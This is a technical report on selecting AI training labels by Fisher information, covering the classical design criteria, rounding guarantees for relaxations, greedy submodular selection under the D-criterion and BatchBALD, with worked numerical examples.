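# Choosing AI training examples by Fisher information, and where the greedy guarantees fail for learned models

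## Paying for labels and what Fisher information measures

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to make when each one takes time or money. Statisticians usually trace it to Kirstine Smith, who published designs for fitting polynomial curves in 1918. In machine learning, the measurement is usually a label, the right answer for one input, which a person or laboratory supplies and a model learns to predict. The classical theory scores a set of candidate measurements by its Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely the labels would determine the model's unknown parameters. For some of these scores, a simple step-by-step search provably comes close to the best possible set. But the theory was developed around models with a handful of parameters, and it is much less clear how much of it holds for neural networks with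 millions or billions of them.

Suppose a company wants to retrain a classifier and has a pool of 100,000 unlabelled customer messages. Experts charge for each message they label, and the budget covers 1,000. Before seeing any labels, the company has to choose the 1,000 messages whose labels will help most. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) poses the problem in this form, with a fixed pool and a fixed number of labels to buy. Budgets can be much smaller. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) considers how to spend that amount on expert help in improving a language model.

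Asking a person to judge a model's output, such as which of two answers is better, is also a way of buying a label. The judgement is the label, and the pair of answers is the input. This report calls such a request an oversight query.

### Buying labels and choosing among labels

Buying labels in this way is called label acquisition. Much recent work on language models addresses a different problem, subset selection, in which the labels already exist and the aim is to train on fewer labelled examples. This reduces computation but not labelling costs. Kirsch and Gal (2022) make the same distinction in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, calling label acquisition active learning and subset selection active sampling.

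*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) studies subset selection. It compares ways of picking training data for a language model from a large existing collection, guided by a few queries from the target task. *LAUD* (2025) studies label acquisition. It repeatedly picks unlabelled examples, obtains annotations for them and fine-tunes a language model on the result. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) covers both problems. Its basic score tracks the probability that the model gives to the reference answer over the course of training, so computing it requires that answer. If experts have not yet written one, the method substitutes a prediction from the model's internal activations.

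A selection rule that uses the labels can discard mislabelled examples or keep the ones that the model gets wrong. Someone deciding which labels to buy cannot do either, because they have not seen the labels yet. Success at subset selection is therefore weak evidence that a method would save money on labels, unless the method scores examples without using their labels.

### From likelihood to information

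A probabilistic model gives each label y a probability p(y | x, θ), where x is the input and θ is a column vector of d parameters. The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of θ, with the label held fixed. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. The score, u, is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ. It points in the direction in which changing θ increases the label's log probability fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase.

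If the label really comes from the model at θ, the pulls cancel on average. The expected score is the sum over labels of p times the gradient of log p, which equals the sum of the gradients of p; the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is, so that sum is zero. What remains is the spread of the pulls, and this is the Fisher information matrix:

I(x, θ) = E[uu′]

The prime turns a column into a row, so uu′ is a d-by-d matrix whose entries are products of pairs of slopes. Differentiating the log-likelihood a second time shows that the Fisher information matrix, the expected value of uu′, also equals minus the expected matrix of second derivatives. It therefore measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, on average, around the true parameters. When the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, few values of θ are plausible.

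In linear regression the label is y = θ′x + e, where the noise e is normal with mean zero and variance s². Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is −(y − θ′x)²/(2s²). Its gradient is (y − θ′x)x/s², which is ex/s². The outer product is e²xx′/s⁴, and since e² averages s²,

I(x, θ) = xx′/s²

Halving the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the information, and so does doubling the length of x. The unknown θ has dropped out.

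Logistic regression handles yes-or-no labels, coded 1 and 0. The probability of a yes is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ′x)), and the score works out to (y − p)x. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a coin with bias p, so

I(x, θ) = p(1 − p)xx′

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99 per cent sure, so for input vectors of the same length and direction, an undecided case carries about 25 times the information. Here the information depends on θ, because p does. The buyer therefore needs a rough model before scoring the pool. *LAUD* calls this difficulty the cold start and addresses it by starting from an off-the-shelf language model.

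An oversight query fits the same formula under the usual model of pairwise choice. If vectors a and b describe the two answers, the judge's preference follows a logistic regression on the difference z = a − b, and the information is p(1 − p)zz′. A query provides almost no information about the parameters when the judge is nearly certain to prefer one answer, because p is close to 0 or 1. The same is true when the answers are almost identical, because z is close to zero, even though the label is then highly uncertain.

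For a set of examples whose labels are independent, the log-likelihoods add and so do the scores. The cross terms between two examples average to zero, because each score does. Hence the information of a set S is a plain sum,

M(S) = Σ I(x, θ), over the x in S

as Kirsch and Gal also state for the models used in deep learning. A buyer can compute one matrix per candidate and add them up.

None of these formulas contains y. The expectation has averaged it out, using the model's own probabilities for the labels, and this is what makes the matrix usable for purchasing: the company can compute it before paying anyone. The curvature after the label arrives, known as the observed information, can be another matter. Suppose a neural network computes the log-odds of a yes as some nonlinear function f of its parameters. For one labelled example, minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood is

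p(1 − p)∇f∇f′ − (y − p)∇²f

where ∇f is the gradient of f and ∇²f its matrix of second derivatives. The label enters through the last term. That term averages to zero over the model's predictions, and it vanishes altogether when f is linear, as in logistic regression. Kirsch and Gal draw a neat consequence for linear models of this type: to the accuracy of their approximation, a buyer choosing by information gain does as well as someone who could already see the labels. For a nonlinear network the equivalence holds only if one drops the last term, which is common practice.

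### What the matrix implies about error

The Cramér–Rao bound turns information into a limit on accuracy. For one parameter the argument is short. Let T be any unbiased estimate, meaning that its average is θ whatever θ happens to be. Differentiating that statement with respect to θ shows that the covariance of T with the score is exactly 1. A squared covariance can never exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of the score is the information, so the variance of T is at least one divided by the information. With several parameters the bound becomes

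Cov(T) ≥ M⁻¹

in the sense that, for every combination of parameters a′θ, the variance of a′T is at least a′M⁻¹a. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) credits the inequality to Rao and Darmois in 1945 and Cramér in 1946, each working independently.

The inverse of the Fisher information is a lower bound on variance only for unbiased estimators. *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (Vos, 2026) works through a classic example that Joseph Hodges devised in 1951. His estimator is the mean of n normal observations with variance one, halved whenever it falls within n^(−1/4) of zero. If the true value is zero, the limiting variance is a quarter of the inverse information. But with 1,000 observations, the mean squared error for some true values close to zero rises to about six times that of the ordinary mean. Weight decay, which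 pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, also introduces bias, so the inverse information is not a strict lower bound on the error of such a network.

Maximum likelihood reaches the bound in large samples. At the estimate θ̂ the total score is zero. Expanding it around the true value θ₀ gives, approximately,

θ̂ − θ₀ = M⁻¹U

where U is the total score at θ₀. U is a sum of many independent terms with mean zero and covariance M, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal, and θ̂ − θ₀ is close to normal with covariance M⁻¹MM⁻¹ = M⁻¹. In linear regression with known noise variance this holds exactly at any sample size, provided M has an inverse.

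With two parameters, the values that are plausible given the labels, at the 95 per cent level, fill an ellipse on a plot of θ₂ against θ₁. The ellipse is centred on the estimate θ̂ and contains every θ for which (θ − θ̂)′M(θ − θ̂) is at most 5.99. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of M, the directions in which M simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The variance along each axis is one over its eigenvalue, so the ellipse is narrow where there is much information and long where there is little. With more parameters, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid.

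Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the pool holds only two kinds of input, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ninety-nine labels on the first kind and one on the second give eigenvalues of 99 and 1, and the ellipse extends 0.25 from the dot horizontally and 2.45 vertically. Fifty labels on each give a circle of radius 0.35. Its area is about a fifth of the ellipse's, and the sum of the two variances falls from 1.01 to 0.04. The D-criterion ranks sets of labels by the area (or volume), and the A-criterion ranks them by the sum. The ellipse's axes need not be horizontal and vertical. A hundred labels on the input (1, 1) give a precise estimate of θ₁ + θ₂ but no information about θ₁ − θ₂, so the ellipse becomes an infinitely long diagonal strip.

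Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example of how many labels this can save in a large pool. Their linear regression has d directions, one common and the rest rare. With d = 100 and 100,000 messages, the pool would hold 99,010 messages of the common kind and 10 of each of the 99 rare kinds. They measure error as average predictive loss over the pool. Labeling m messages at random gives an error of d/m, here 100/m. The best allocation spends about half the labels on the common kind and spreads the rest evenly over the rare ones. Its error stays below 4/m however large d is, so with d = 100 it needs roughly 1/25 as many labels to reach the same error.

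But those rates hold only for large m. With the company's 1,000 labels, random buying would miss about 90 of the 99 rare kinds on average. M would then have no inverse, so the formula 100/m does not apply. The pool is also an extreme example, built to make the point. If all directions were equally common, random buying would be close to the best allocation.

### The conditions

Predicting error from the Fisher information matrix requires a correct model, an invertible matrix and enough data. Later sections depend on whether large networks meet these conditions. *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (Sourati, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2016) states them for classifiers. The labels must come from the model at some true parameter value, and different parameter values must produce different distributions. The log-likelihood must be smooth. The training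 examples must be independent draws, which a buyer's hand-picked list is not. If the buyer fixes the list before any label arrives, the labels can still be independent and the matrices still add. If later choices depend on earlier labels, the normal approximation needs a further argument. The total score may be zero at several parameter values, and the theorem guarantees only that some sequence of these solutions approaches the true value. Sourati and colleagues have to assume that training finds the right one.

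If the model is wrong, the labels we buy can give a poor fit even when the Fisher information matrix looks excellent. Suppose we fit a straight line to inputs between −1 and 1. The most informative plan puts half the labels at each end. If the truth is y = x², the labels at both ends average 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and its prediction at the midpoint is off by 1. Buying more labels at the ends shrinks the ellipse but does not reduce this error. Labels in the middle would have revealed the error, but they are the least informative under the straight-line model.

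The matrix M is invertible only if the labeled examples give some information in every direction, which the diagonal strip did not. In linear and logistic regression, M is never invertible when there are fewer labels than parameters. Large networks normally have fewer labels than parameters, and the usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to M.

It is harder to say how much data is enough. Vos stresses that the large-sample theorem describes the shape of the estimate's distribution and does not guarantee that its variance is near the inverse information at any given sample size. For example, suppose nine in ten messages of some kind deserve a yes, and the company buys five labels to estimate the log-odds. The information is 5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.45, which would put the variance at about 2.2. But with probability 0.59 all five labels are yes, and then the maximum-likelihood estimate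 is infinite.

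## What is proved about the D- and A-criteria

Kirstine Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, fitted polynomials by least squares and looked for the placement of observations that minimizes the largest uncertainty in any fitted value across the working range. For a straight line, the best placement is half the observations at each end, which is the plan that failed for y = x² in the previous section. Smith recognized that her best designs have only just enough distinct points to fit the curve, so they can't be used to check whether the curve has the right form. She also worked out compromises that spread observations evenly and add clusters at the ends.

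Few statisticians noticed the paper for about 40 years, according to Sharon Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*. The general theory dates from around 1960, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved its best-known theorem in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960).

### The criteria

If one set of labels gives more information than another in every direction, it is better. Usually one set gives more in some directions and less in others, so the buyer needs a rule for turning the matrix M into a single number. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, credit Kiefer with the convention of naming these rules by letters. The five rules below all assume that M has an inverse.

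| Criterion | Choose the set with | Effect on the confidence ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| D | the largest det M | smallest volume |
| A | the smallest tr M⁻¹ | smallest sum of squared axis lengths |
| E | the largest minimum eigenvalue of M | shortest longest axis |
| V | the smallest average of x′M⁻¹x over the inputs of interest | smallest average squared width, measured along those inputs |
| G | the smallest maximum of x′M⁻¹x over the inputs of interest | smallest greatest width, measured along those inputs |

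Here det is the determinant, which equals the product of the eigenvalues, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In linear regression, x′M⁻¹x is the variance of the model's prediction at the input x, and in logistic regression it is approximately the variance of the predicted log-odds. Smith used the G-criterion.

V is probably closest to what the company with the customer messages wants, because the company cares about predictions, not the parameters themselves. *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) supports this by showing that the V-objective appears in both an upper and a lower bound on excess risk, the extra prediction error that comes from estimating the parameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues averaged the same kind of error over their pool. To use V, the company has to say which inputs matter.

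### Where D and A disagree

Suppose the labels bought so far give the diagonal information matrix diag(100, 1), and the budget allows one more label. Example u would add 200 to the first entry, and example v would add 1 to the second.

Adding u raises the determinant from 100 to 300, while adding v raises it only to 200, so u is better by the D-criterion. The trace of the inverse starts at 1.01. Adding u lowers it to 1/300 + 1, about 1.003, while adding v lowers it to 1/100 + 1/2 = 0.51, so v is better by the A-criterion, by a wide margin.

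At the 95 per cent level, the original ellipse extends 0.24 horizontally and 2.45 vertically from its centre and has an area of 1.88. With u, it extends 0.14 by 2.45 and its area falls to 1.09. With v, it extends 0.24 by 1.73 and its area falls to 1.33. So u produces the smaller ellipse but leaves the long axis unchanged.

D depends on proportional changes, so tripling the information along any axis triples the determinant, even if that axis was already short. A depends on absolute variance, and the variance along the first axis was only 0.01, so no label along it could have beaten v on A. Chamon and Ribeiro (2017), in *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design*, make the same point with derivatives. If c is the variance along one axis, the derivative of log det M⁻¹ with respect to c is 1/c, and the derivative of tr M⁻¹ is 1. They warn against the common practice of substituting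 D for A unless the problem keeps the ellipsoid roughly symmetrical.

D and A disagree in this example only because u adds more than 100 to the first entry while v adds 1 to the second. If both added 1, the determinants would be 101 for u and 200 for v, and both criteria would rank v first. When the two criteria differ, A is not always the better guide. If every future message lies along the first axis, the second parameter has no effect on any prediction, so V ranks u first and the money spent on v is wasted.

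### Units

The A-criterion adds variances of different parameters together, so its ranking depends on the units. Suppose the first feature in the example is a message's length in characters, and we measure it in hundreds of characters instead. The coefficient becomes 100 times as large, its variance becomes 10,000 times as large, and the information matrix changes from diag(100, 1) to diag(0.01, 1). Choosing u now gives a trace of about 34.3, and choosing v gives 100.5. The A-criterion's choice therefore changes from v to u, although the messages, labels and predictions are the same.

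The determinants are now 0.03 and 0.02, still in the ratio of three to two. Any invertible linear change of parameters φ = Tθ preserves this ratio. The new information matrix is (T⁻¹)′MT⁻¹, and its determinant is det M divided by (det T)². That divisor is the same for every set of labels, so the ranking does not change. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) extends the argument to smooth, one-to-one nonlinear changes, where the factor comes from the matrix of derivatives and also does not depend on the inputs. The V and G rankings do not change either, since the variance of a prediction does not depend on how the model is parameterized. Multiplying the whole matrix by one constant leaves the ranking unchanged under every standard criterion, as *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) notes. The A ranking can change only when some directions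 are rescaled more than others.

A statistician with two or three physical parameters can choose sensible units for them, but network parameters have no natural units. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Doubling the bias and all the incoming weights of such a neuron, and halving its outgoing weights, does not change any prediction. But the variances of the doubled parameters quadruple, and those of the halved ones fall to a quarter. The A-criterion can therefore lead to different choices of training examples for two networks that make identical predictions.

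### The trace of the information matrix

The T-criterion maximises tr M. It looks like a simpler form of the A-criterion, and people confuse the two. In *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026) survey active learning methods and describe A-optimality as maximising the trace of the Fisher information matrix. Huan and colleagues point out that this is not equivalent to minimising the trace of the inverse, as A-optimality requires.

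The difference matters because T ignores redundancy. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so each example has a fixed score whichever other examples are chosen. In *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) call exact optimisation of T trivial for this reason, because in linear regression one takes the k longest input vectors. A hundred labels on the input (1, 1) give an information matrix with a trace of 200, while fifty on (1, 0) and fifty on (0, 1) give one with a trace of only 100. Maximising T therefore favours the first plan, which gives the infinitely long strip described in the previous section.

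For a single example, the trace of the information matrix equals the expected squared length of the gradient. Picking the examples with the largest expected squared gradient length is therefore T-optimal design, even when it is called something else.

Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, sets out a family, due to Kiefer, that contains four of the criteria. Each is a kind of average of the eigenvalues, obtained by raising them to a power p, taking the mean and undoing the power. The lower p is, the more the average depends on the smallest eigenvalue. For the two purchases in the example:

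| Criterion | Average of the eigenvalues | After u (300 and 1) | After v (100 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, p = 1 | arithmetic mean | 150.5 | 51 |
| D, p → 0 | geometric mean | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| A, p = −1 | harmonic mean | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| E, p → −∞ | minimum | 1 | 2 |

The ranking flips at about p = −0.1, so on this pair D gives the same answer as T. In general D is much safer than T, because a single direction with no information makes the determinant zero. Tarek does give a justification for T, deriving it from one measure of how far the labels are expected to move a prior distribution. He also warns that "T-optimality" is the name of an unrelated criterion for distinguishing rival models.

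### The equivalence theorem

How could anyone know that a proposed plan is the best one? Comparing it with every alternative is hopeless: there are far too many ways to choose 1,000 messages from 100,000. For D there is a quick check, provided one thinks in proportions. Let a design give each input x a weight, the share of the labels spent on it, and let M be the weighted sum of the matrices xx′. The weights add up to one, and the model has d parameters. Write h(x) = x′M⁻¹x. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that these three statements are equivalent:

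1. The design maximises det M.
2. The design minimises the largest value of h(x).
3. The largest value of h(x) is exactly d.

D-optimality, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, is equivalent to G-optimality, which minimizes the largest prediction variance.

The proof starts from the average of h(x) over the design's own weights, which is tr(M⁻¹M) = d. The maximum is at least the average, so the largest h(x) is at least d for every design. (Smith showed this for polynomials in 1918. With N observations of variance s² and n + 1 coefficients, the largest variance of a fitted value is at least (n + 1)s²/N.) Moving a small share of the labels to an input x changes log det M at the rate h(x) − d. At a D-optimal design no such move can increase log det M, so h(x) is at most d everywhere and its largest value is exactly d. Conversely, if the largest h(x) is d, no small move increases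 log det M. Since log det M is a concave function of the weights, it has no local peaks below the highest one, so the design is D-optimal.

We can apply the theorem by computing h(x) for every input in the pool and comparing the largest value with the number of parameters. For example, a straight line on inputs between −1 and 1 has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Putting half the labels at each end makes M the identity and h(x) = 1 + x². The maximum is 2, so this design is D-optimal. A more cautious design puts a third of the labels at each end and a third in the middle, where they could reveal a curve. Then h(x) = 1 + 1.5x², which has a maximum of 2.5, so this design is not D-optimal for a line.

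The check also bounds how far a design is from optimal. Because log det M is concave, the best design's log determinant exceeds a given design's by at most the largest h(x) minus d. For the cautious plan, this bound is 0.5 and the true gap is 0.41. The plan therefore needs about 22 per cent more labels to match the optimal determinant, but the extra labels may be worth collecting to test the model.

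The theorem applies to logistic regression once the buyer has fixed a rough θ and multiplied each x by the square root of p(1 − p). *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) notes that other smooth criteria also have equivalence theorems if they are suitably convex or concave. For the A-criterion, the condition is that x′M⁻²x does not exceed tr M⁻¹ for any x. Work on language models still uses the result, for example in a proof about learning from preferences in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026).

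### Adding a prior

Each criterion has a Bayesian version that replaces M with M + P, where P is the inverse of the prior covariance. P represents what the buyer knows about the parameters before buying anything. In linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, (M + P)⁻¹ is exactly the covariance of the parameters after the labels arrive, whatever the labels turn out to be.

The Bayesian D-criterion then maximises the expected information gain, ½[log det(M + P) − log det P], which is the average reduction in entropy. The A-criterion uses the trace of (M + P)⁻¹, which is the expected squared error of the parameter estimates. M no longer has to be invertible as long as P is, which is why almost everyone who works with fewer labels than parameters uses this form.

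Usually P is the small multiple of the identity mentioned earlier, called a ridge term, and this choice brings back the problem of units. Bayesian D is unaffected by a change of parameters only if the prior changes with them, and a fixed multiple of the identity does not. If we rescale the network as above and add the same ridge, the ranking of purchases under D can change too. The effect is small in directions where the labels supply much more information than the ridge, but in directions where they supply almost none, the ridge makes up most of the total.

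### From proportions to purchases

The equivalence theorem applies to fractional shares of a budget, but labels come only in whole numbers. Finding the best whole-number set is NP-hard for the D-, A- and E-criteria, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For D without a prior, even approximating the optimum arbitrarily closely is NP-hard, as *On proportional volume sampling for experimental design in general spaces* (2020) recounts.

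The standard workaround has two steps. The first step lets each example in the pool take any weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the budget k. Solvers can handle this convex relaxation because the D-, A-, E-, V- and G-criteria all become convex problems when written suitably. The second step rounds the fractional weights to get an actual set of examples.

Rounding the relaxed optimum to whole numbers of labels can make the result worse. With three labels to divide between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and repeats allowed, the relaxed optimum assigns 1.5 labels to each input, and the trace of the inverse information matrix is 1.33. The best whole-number allocation assigns two labels to one input and one to the other, which gives a trace of 1.5, or 12.5 per cent worse.

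The relaxation is useful even before rounding. Every allowed selection of examples is also a permitted set of weights, so none can beat the relaxed optimum. The gap between a selection's value and that optimum is therefore an upper bound on how much the selection could be improved, whatever method produced it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a rounding guarantee that covers A, D, E, V and G when each example can be chosen at most once. For any ε up to 1/3, 5d/ε² labels are enough to come within a factor of 1 + 8ε of the best possible set. They measure D by (det M)^(−1/d), so that doubling the information halves every criterion. Their method starts from an arbitrary list and swaps examples in and out until the list's information is at least 1 − ε times that of the relaxed solution in every direction, up to constants. The same argument then works for every criterion, because the resulting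 ellipsoid fits inside a slightly enlarged copy of the ideal one. The guarantee also covers the Bayesian versions. For A, earlier guarantees of this closeness needed a number of labels that grew with the square of the number of parameters.

The theorem's constants are large. With 1,000 labels, it applies to at most 22 parameters and guarantees only a result within a factor of 3.7 of the optimum. For a guarantee within 10 per cent, it needs 32,000 labels per parameter. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they did not try to improve these constants, and in their experiments the algorithm worked with as few as 1.2 labels per parameter.

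Later bounds are much tighter. *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials* (Lau, Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives a deterministic rounding method for choosing k labels to fit d parameters. For any k of at least d, it comes within a factor of k/(k − d + 1) of the optimum for A, and at least as close for D. Nikolov, Singh and Tantipongpipat had already reached these ratios by random sampling. With 1,000 labels and 100 parameters, the factor is 1.11 for A and about 1.05 for D. For E, which depends entirely on the worst direction, it is 2.13. With only 100 labels, one per parameter, the factor for A rises to 100, but the factor for D stays below e, about 2.72.

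But the method may select the same example for labeling more than once. That makes sense for an oversight query, since a second judge may disagree with the first, but less sense for a message whose correct category is clear, because the second label would repeat the first. If repeats are not allowed, the looser theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues applies.

None of these results helps when the budget is smaller than the number of parameters and there is no prior. Computation is a second obstacle. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the swapping method takes about nd² operations for n examples and d parameters, or a billion for 100,000 messages and 100 parameters. A network with a million parameters has an information matrix with a trillion entries. The relaxation also has to be solved before rounding can begin, whereas greedy selection skips it and builds the list one example at a time.

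## What is proved about greedy selection under the D-criterion

The company can choose from about 10^2430 possible lists of 1,000 messages, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Greedy selection may not find the best list. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the message with the largest marginal gain, which is how much that message improves the criterion given the messages already on the list. Choosing 1,000 messages this way takes about 99.5 million gain calculations, one for each remaining message at each step.

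The criterion in this section is the Bayesian D-criterion with a ridge term r:

f(S) = log det(I + M/r)

M is the summed information of the examples in S. Since f(S) equals log det(rI + M) minus a constant, the set that maximises f also maximises det(rI + M). Subtracting the constant makes f zero for the empty set, which the theorem below requires.

### Diminishing returns

A set function is submodular if the marginal gain from adding an example never rises as the set grows, and monotone if that gain is never negative. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates submodularity with sensors that each cover a disc of floor. A new sensor adds only the part of its disc that isn't already covered, and that part never grows as more sensors are placed.

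The log determinant behaves in the same way. Write A for rI + M, and suppose that a new example adds xx′ to it, as in linear regression with noise variance 1. (For logistic regression, multiply x by the square root of p(1 − p) first.) Let v = A^(−1/2)x. Then

A + xx′ = A^(1/2)(I + vv′)A^(1/2)

The matrix I + vv′ stretches vectors along v by a factor of 1 + v′v and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so its determinant is 1 + v′v, which equals 1 + x′A⁻¹x. Determinants multiply, so the marginal gain of x is

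log(1 + x′(rI + M)⁻¹x)

This is never negative, so f is monotone. Now suppose the list already contained one more example, z. The inverse of the larger matrix is

(A + zz′)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹zz′A⁻¹/(1 + z′A⁻¹z)

and therefore

x′(A + zz′)⁻¹x = x′A⁻¹x − (x′A⁻¹z)²/(1 + z′A⁻¹z)

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so adding z cannot increase the marginal gain of x. Repeating this step for every extra example proves that f is submodular. If a label has more than two possible values, an example's information matrix can have rank greater than one. When we write that matrix as GG′, the gain becomes log det(I + G′A⁻¹G), and the same argument works.

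The quantity x′A⁻¹x is the variance of the model's current prediction at x, so greedy D-selection labels the input where this variance is largest. The A-criterion is not submodular in general, as Chamon and Ribeiro note, and needs separate treatment.

Suppose a pool contains (3, 0), an exact copy of it, and (0, 2), with r = 1 and a budget of two labels. The first two inputs each have an initial gain of log 10 = 2.30, and the third has a gain of log 5 = 1.61. Greedy selection first picks one of the two identical inputs, which lowers the gain of the other to log 1.9 = 0.64 but leaves the gain of (0, 2) at 1.61. It therefore picks (0, 2) next and reaches a total of 3.91. Ranking the inputs once and taking the top two would select both copies, for a total of 2.94.

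### The 63 per cent guarantee

Greedy selection is not always optimal. Suppose the pool is (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.2, 7.2), again with r = 1 and two labels to buy. Greedy selection takes (7.2, 7.2) first because it is slightly longer than the others, then adds one of the other two, which gives a log determinant of 8.59. Buying (10, 0) and (0, 10) instead gives 9.23.

To bound how far greedy selection can fall short of the best set, Dutta and colleagues give the standard proof, which Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. Let F be the value of the best set of k examples, and let g be the gap between F and the value of the current greedy list. Adding the entire best set to the list would close the gap, because f is monotone. By diminishing returns, the gains of those k examples, each measured separately against the current list, add up to at least g, so at least one of them has a gain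 of g/k or more. Greedy selection takes the example with the largest gain in the pool, so it also gains at least g/k, and the gap shrinks to at most (1 − 1/k)g.

The gap between the greedy list's value and the best value, F, starts at F. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times F, which is always below F/e, about 0.368F. So the greedy list reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best value.

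The argument also applies beyond k steps. If the company buys 2,000 labels greedily, it gets at least 86 per cent of what the best 1,000 could have given. For monotone submodular functions in general, no method that evaluates f on a manageable number of sets can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the optimum with k labels. Some methods designed for the log determinant, which is one such function, do have stronger guarantees, though.

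### What the percentage means

The 63 per cent guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, so it is easy to overrate. If the best set raises the log determinant by 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), greedy selection is guaranteed to raise it by at least 6.32. The gap can be as large as 3.68 nats, so the greedy set's determinant may be about 40 times smaller than the best set's.

With ten parameters, a factor of 40 in the determinant means a modest loss of precision on average. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid depends on the square root of the determinant, and the ellipsoid has ten axes, so the geometric mean of the standard errors along those axes is larger by the twentieth root of 40, or about 20 per cent. However, the whole loss could fall on one axis, whose standard error would then be 6.3 times as large.

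The bound gets weaker as the labels become more informative. If the best set gains 50 nats over the same ten parameters, greedy selection is guaranteed to gain only 31.6, and its average standard error may be 2.5 times that of the best set. A smaller ridge term also weakens the bound, because it increases the best possible gain.

Singh and Xie (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design*, explain why the greedy theorem does not cover the D-criterion without a ridge. The function log det M is submodular, but it can be negative, and guaranteeing a fixed percentage of the best value is not useful when that value is negative. They also point out that keeping the determinant within a fixed factor of the best requires a bound on the difference between the two log determinants, whereas the theorem bounds their ratio.

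Singh and Xie's own algorithms bound the determinant directly. The algorithms solve the convex relaxation from the previous section and use its weights to sample a set of the right size; deterministic versions also exist. The d-th root of the determinant is always at least 1/e of the best possible, and at least 1 − ε of the best when the number of labels is at least 4d/ε + (12/ε²)log(1/ε). With ten parameters and 1,000 labels this allows ε = 0.17, so the average standard error is at most about 10 per cent above the best, however many nats the best set gains. Solving the relaxation can be slow. Singh and Xie cite a running time that grows with the fifth power of the pool size, although they mention faster solvers.

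These theorems compare the determinants of different sets and guarantee nothing about test accuracy. A determinant can grow through parameters that hardly affect the predictions that matter. If the model is wrong, as in the straight-line example, the set with the largest determinant may be a poor choice.

### Information gain and BatchBALD

For a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, the Bayesian D-criterion maximises the expected information gain, as the previous section explained. With the ridge term as the prior, that gain is

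½ log det(I + M/r)

which is half of f(S). A set that raises the log determinant by 10 nats gives 5 nats of information about the parameters.

Classifiers have no such exact formula, but the guarantee survives. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, study image classifiers that buy labels in batches, because retraining after every label would be slow. An earlier method, BALD, scores each image by the mutual information between its label and the network's parameters. The score is high when plausible versions of the network are each confident but disagree with one another. Taking the highest-scoring images counts shared information several times, just as ranking the pool once did in the example with the copy. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole:

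J(S) = H(y_S) − H(y_S | θ)

Here y_S denotes the labels in the batch, H(y_S) is their joint entropy, and H(y_S | θ) is the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known.

The proof that J is submodular needs only one assumption, that the labels are independent of each other once the parameters are known. Under that assumption the second term is a plain sum over the examples. The marginal gain of an example with label y, added to a set A, is then

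H(y | y_A) − H(y | θ)

Knowing more labels can only reduce the expected uncertainty about y, so the first part of the gain never rises as A grows. The second part does not depend on A, so J is submodular. J is also monotone, because knowing θ reduces the expected uncertainty about y at least as much as knowing y_A does, which means the gain is never negative. J is zero for the empty set. The argument does not require a linear model or a normal distribution.

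The independence assumption can fail when one person supplies many labels. Suppose we want to learn which of two styles people prefer, and both are equally likely. There is also a 50% chance that the judge misread the instructions and reversed every answer. An ordinary query alone reveals nothing about the preference because the answer may be reversed, and a control question with a known answer reveals only whether the judge reversed the answers. Together they reveal the preference, so the second question is worth more after the first, which violates diminishing returns. Treating the reversal as another unknown parameter makes the labels independent again, but the guarantee then covers information about the preference and the reversal together, and we may care only about the preference.

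J is hard to compute because the joint entropy is a sum over every possible combination of labels, and a batch of ten images with ten classes has ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues compute it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimate it from 10,000 random samples. They also approximate the distribution over parameters using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The theorem assumes exact gains, so it applies to an idealised version of the method. Kirsch and colleagues say that both approximations introduce noise, and suggest that estimation noise may be why performance fell slightly with batches of 40.

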